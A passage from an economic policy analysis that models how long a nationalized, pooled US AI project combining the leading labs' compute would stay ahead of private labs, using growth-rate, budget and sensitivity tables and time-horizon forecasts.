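Dividing both sides by *S*^*t* and taking logarithms gives the break-even time:

*t* = ln *P* / ln(*G* / *S*).

This is the first section's formula without the delay. The table uses *P* = 4.5. The fourth column adds a year in which chips already on order keep arriving. In the last column, serving chips also move to training, which raises the gain to 6.75.

| Private growth a year | State growth a year | Lead lasts | With one-year delay | With serving chips moved too |
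|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 3 times | 2 times | 3.7 years | 4.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 4 times | 3 times | 5.2 years | 6.2 years | 7.6 years |

The last column is too favorable to ending the products because it leaves out the lost revenue. If private compute tripled every year and the loss of customers cut the state's annual growth from 2 times to 1.5 times, the lead would last 3.8 years instead of 5.7, which is less than the 4.7 years the project would get by keeping the products. Ending them would lengthen the lead only if Congress replaced the revenue.

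A one-year delay looks reasonable for chips and buildings. Epoch AI lists sites that companies expect to finish well after any takeover in 2027. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic should reach 1.7 million H100 equivalents in March 2028, about twice its planned size in mid-2026. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

Money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out is less certain. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Lenders usually attach conditions to each payment, so a takeover could interrupt the later stages.

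The effects of lost investment would also arrive in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a wait of about half a year for a large chip purchase, one to two years for a data center, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Chip orders could therefore fall within months of a takeover, while the effect of a canceled factory might not appear until the 2030s.

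### How fast each side would grow

Recent private growth supports a *G* between 2.5 and 4. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Since chips also get cheaper, tripling spending in a year buys almost 4 times as much computing power. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023 (Epoch AI). The two labs can outgrow the industry only until they use most of its chips, so a *G* of 4 could last a few years at most.

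Private growth could also slow sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut spending sharply if their investments fail to earn revenue, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's work on lead times, investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they fund the next, and each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On that reasoning, a lab would reach a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

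A compute stock that grew from OpenAI's $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 would increase in value by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and in computing power by a factor of about 2. At that rate, a state project that doubled its compute annually would never lose its lead. OpenAI's spending growth has not yet slowed to that rate. Lenders were also willing to advance nearly $50 billion against Anthropic's future payments for a program it announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion.

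The historical record for government computing is much weaker. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. The public share of AI supercomputing fell from about 60% to 15%. With a pooling gain of 4.5, those growth rates give a break-even time of 4.3 years, not counting any delay. Given the statistical uncertainty in both rates, it could be between 2.5 and almost 12 years.

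Governments bought those machines mainly for scientific research, while companies paid for frontier AI. A government that owned the leading labs would have much more reason to expand its computing, so the 1.9 figure may be too low. The figure also comes from a period without a takeover, so it is poor evidence of what Congress would do after one.

Compute would keep growing for a while even if the state froze spending on it. Suppose purchases of compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and the state then held annual spending at the last year's level in dollars. Each year's budget would still buy about 30% more compute than the year before. Ignoring chips that wear out, the total stock of compute would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. After about 3.3 years, a pooled project that started with 4.5 times the largest lab's compute would have less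 than that lab would have had if its compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

### What matching private spending would cost

The state would have to raise its budget by about 54% a year to double its purchases of computing every year, since cheaper chips would provide the rest. It would have to raise its budget by 70% a year to match the recent growth of the hyperscalers' capex. Both paths in the table start from $190 billion in 2026, the midpoint of the estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic. GDP starts from $32 trillion, which is Berg and Ho's figure for 2025 plus 5%, and grows at 5% a year.

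| Year | Budget growing 70% a year | Share of GDP | Budget that doubles compute purchases | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $323 billion | 1.0% | $292 billion | 0.9% |
| 2028 | $549 billion | 1.6% | $450 billion | 1.3% |
| 2029 | $933 billion | 2.5% | $692 billion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $1,587 billion | 4.1% | $1,064 billion | 2.7% |

Either budget would exceed Apollo's peak share of GDP in its first year. By 2030 the faster-growing one would exceed US defense spending, which is roughly 3% of GDP. If Congress held the project to Apollo's 0.8%, it would have about $269 billion in 2027, but its compute purchases would then grow less than 1.4-fold a year.

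If the state kept selling the labs' products, customers could pay for part of the compute, although serving them and paying staff would use up much of the revenue.

Private companies could not keep up the 70% path for long either. The hyperscalers' capex would grow from $800 billion in 2026 to about $6.7 trillion in 2030, or 17% of US GDP. Epoch AI argues that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Private labs would therefore be slowing down too, and the state would probably not need the largest budgets in the table to keep its lead.

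### Which assumption matters most

In the base case, the pooling gain is 4.5, private growth is 3, state growth is 2 and the delay is one year. These assumptions give a lead of 4.7 years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before investment falls | 0.5 to 2 years | 4.2 to 5.7 years |
| Pooling gain | 1.6 to 7 times | 2.2 to 5.8 years |
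| Private growth | 4 down to 2.5 times a year | 3.2 to 7.7 years |
| State growth | 1.5 to 2.7 times a year | 3.2 to 15 years |

The length of the lead depends most on how fast the state's compute grows. The low end of the growth range is close to what a frozen budget would produce after a few years, and the high end is the rate Pilz and colleagues found for companies' leading systems. The lead lengthens very quickly as the state's growth rate approaches the rate private labs would have had, and it never ends if the two are equal. The pooling gain matters less because the lead depends on its logarithm, so doubling the gain adds only 1.7 years.

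In the weakest form of pooling, a state would merge only OpenAI and Anthropic and start with a lead of 1.6 times. If it kept the labs' customers and their suppliers' trust, so that compute grew 2.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the lead would last about 5.5 years. That is longer than in the base case, even though the base case starts with almost three times the gain.

Most of these inputs come from Epoch AI or people who have worked with it, so an error in its estimates of chip sales or lab compute would affect several rows.

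*G* would be much lower if the government took over the labs after a market crash. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership in that situation, arguing that the labs' products do a lot of good even if shareholders never profit. Private investment would already have fallen, so nationalization would drive little away, and even modest public spending could keep the merged project ahead. But Congress would have to fund companies that investors had just judged unprofitable, and those companies would have little customer revenue to spare for growth.

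### Short and long horizons

The value of the lead depends on how much compute it takes to reach a goal, such as building an AI system that can do most research on its own. The table uses the base case and assumes that the merger takes no time.

| Compute needed, relative to the largest lab today | Private lab reaches it in | Pooled project reaches it in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
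| 100 times | 4.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 10.5 years |

Pooling saves more than a year if the goal is close, but it causes a two-year delay if the goal needs 10,000 times today's compute. Nobody knows how much compute the goal needs. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027, which would favor pooling if the state could act in time. In a late 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The growth rates in these tables could not hold for two decades, and the outcome over that period would depend mostly on whether Congress kept paying.

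No published model seems to combine the pooling gain with the loss of investment. The closest, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), models only the slowdown. It uses the "time horizon" measure from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

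In the model, a longer time horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. If all of a lab's research compute grows at one steady rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Cutting compute growth from 3-fold to 2-fold a year would therefore stretch the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 11.

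They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years, because reaching a harder goal takes more years of slow growth. A national project with a shrinking budget would face the same problem.

Their estimates also imply that pooling, by using 4.5 times as much compute for training, would roughly double the time horizon at once. If compute for experiments also grew 4.5-fold, better algorithms would eventually raise the gain to almost 4-fold, or a little over a year of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year is similar, although the two calculations work quite differently.

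Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they expected, but flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider this decisive. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The one-time gain from pooling would also shrink, since each extra unit of compute would add less.

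Their model also rules out progress that feeds on itself without new hardware, because it treats compute for experiments as the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes that assumption, arguing that once AI systems can do AI research, they may improve algorithms faster and faster on existing chips, and that there is a good chance a lack of compute would not stop this. If that is right, reaching automated research a year earlier could matter more than any compute private investors would have added later. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions, but a government convinced by them would have reason to pool the labs even if it expected investment to collapse afterwards.
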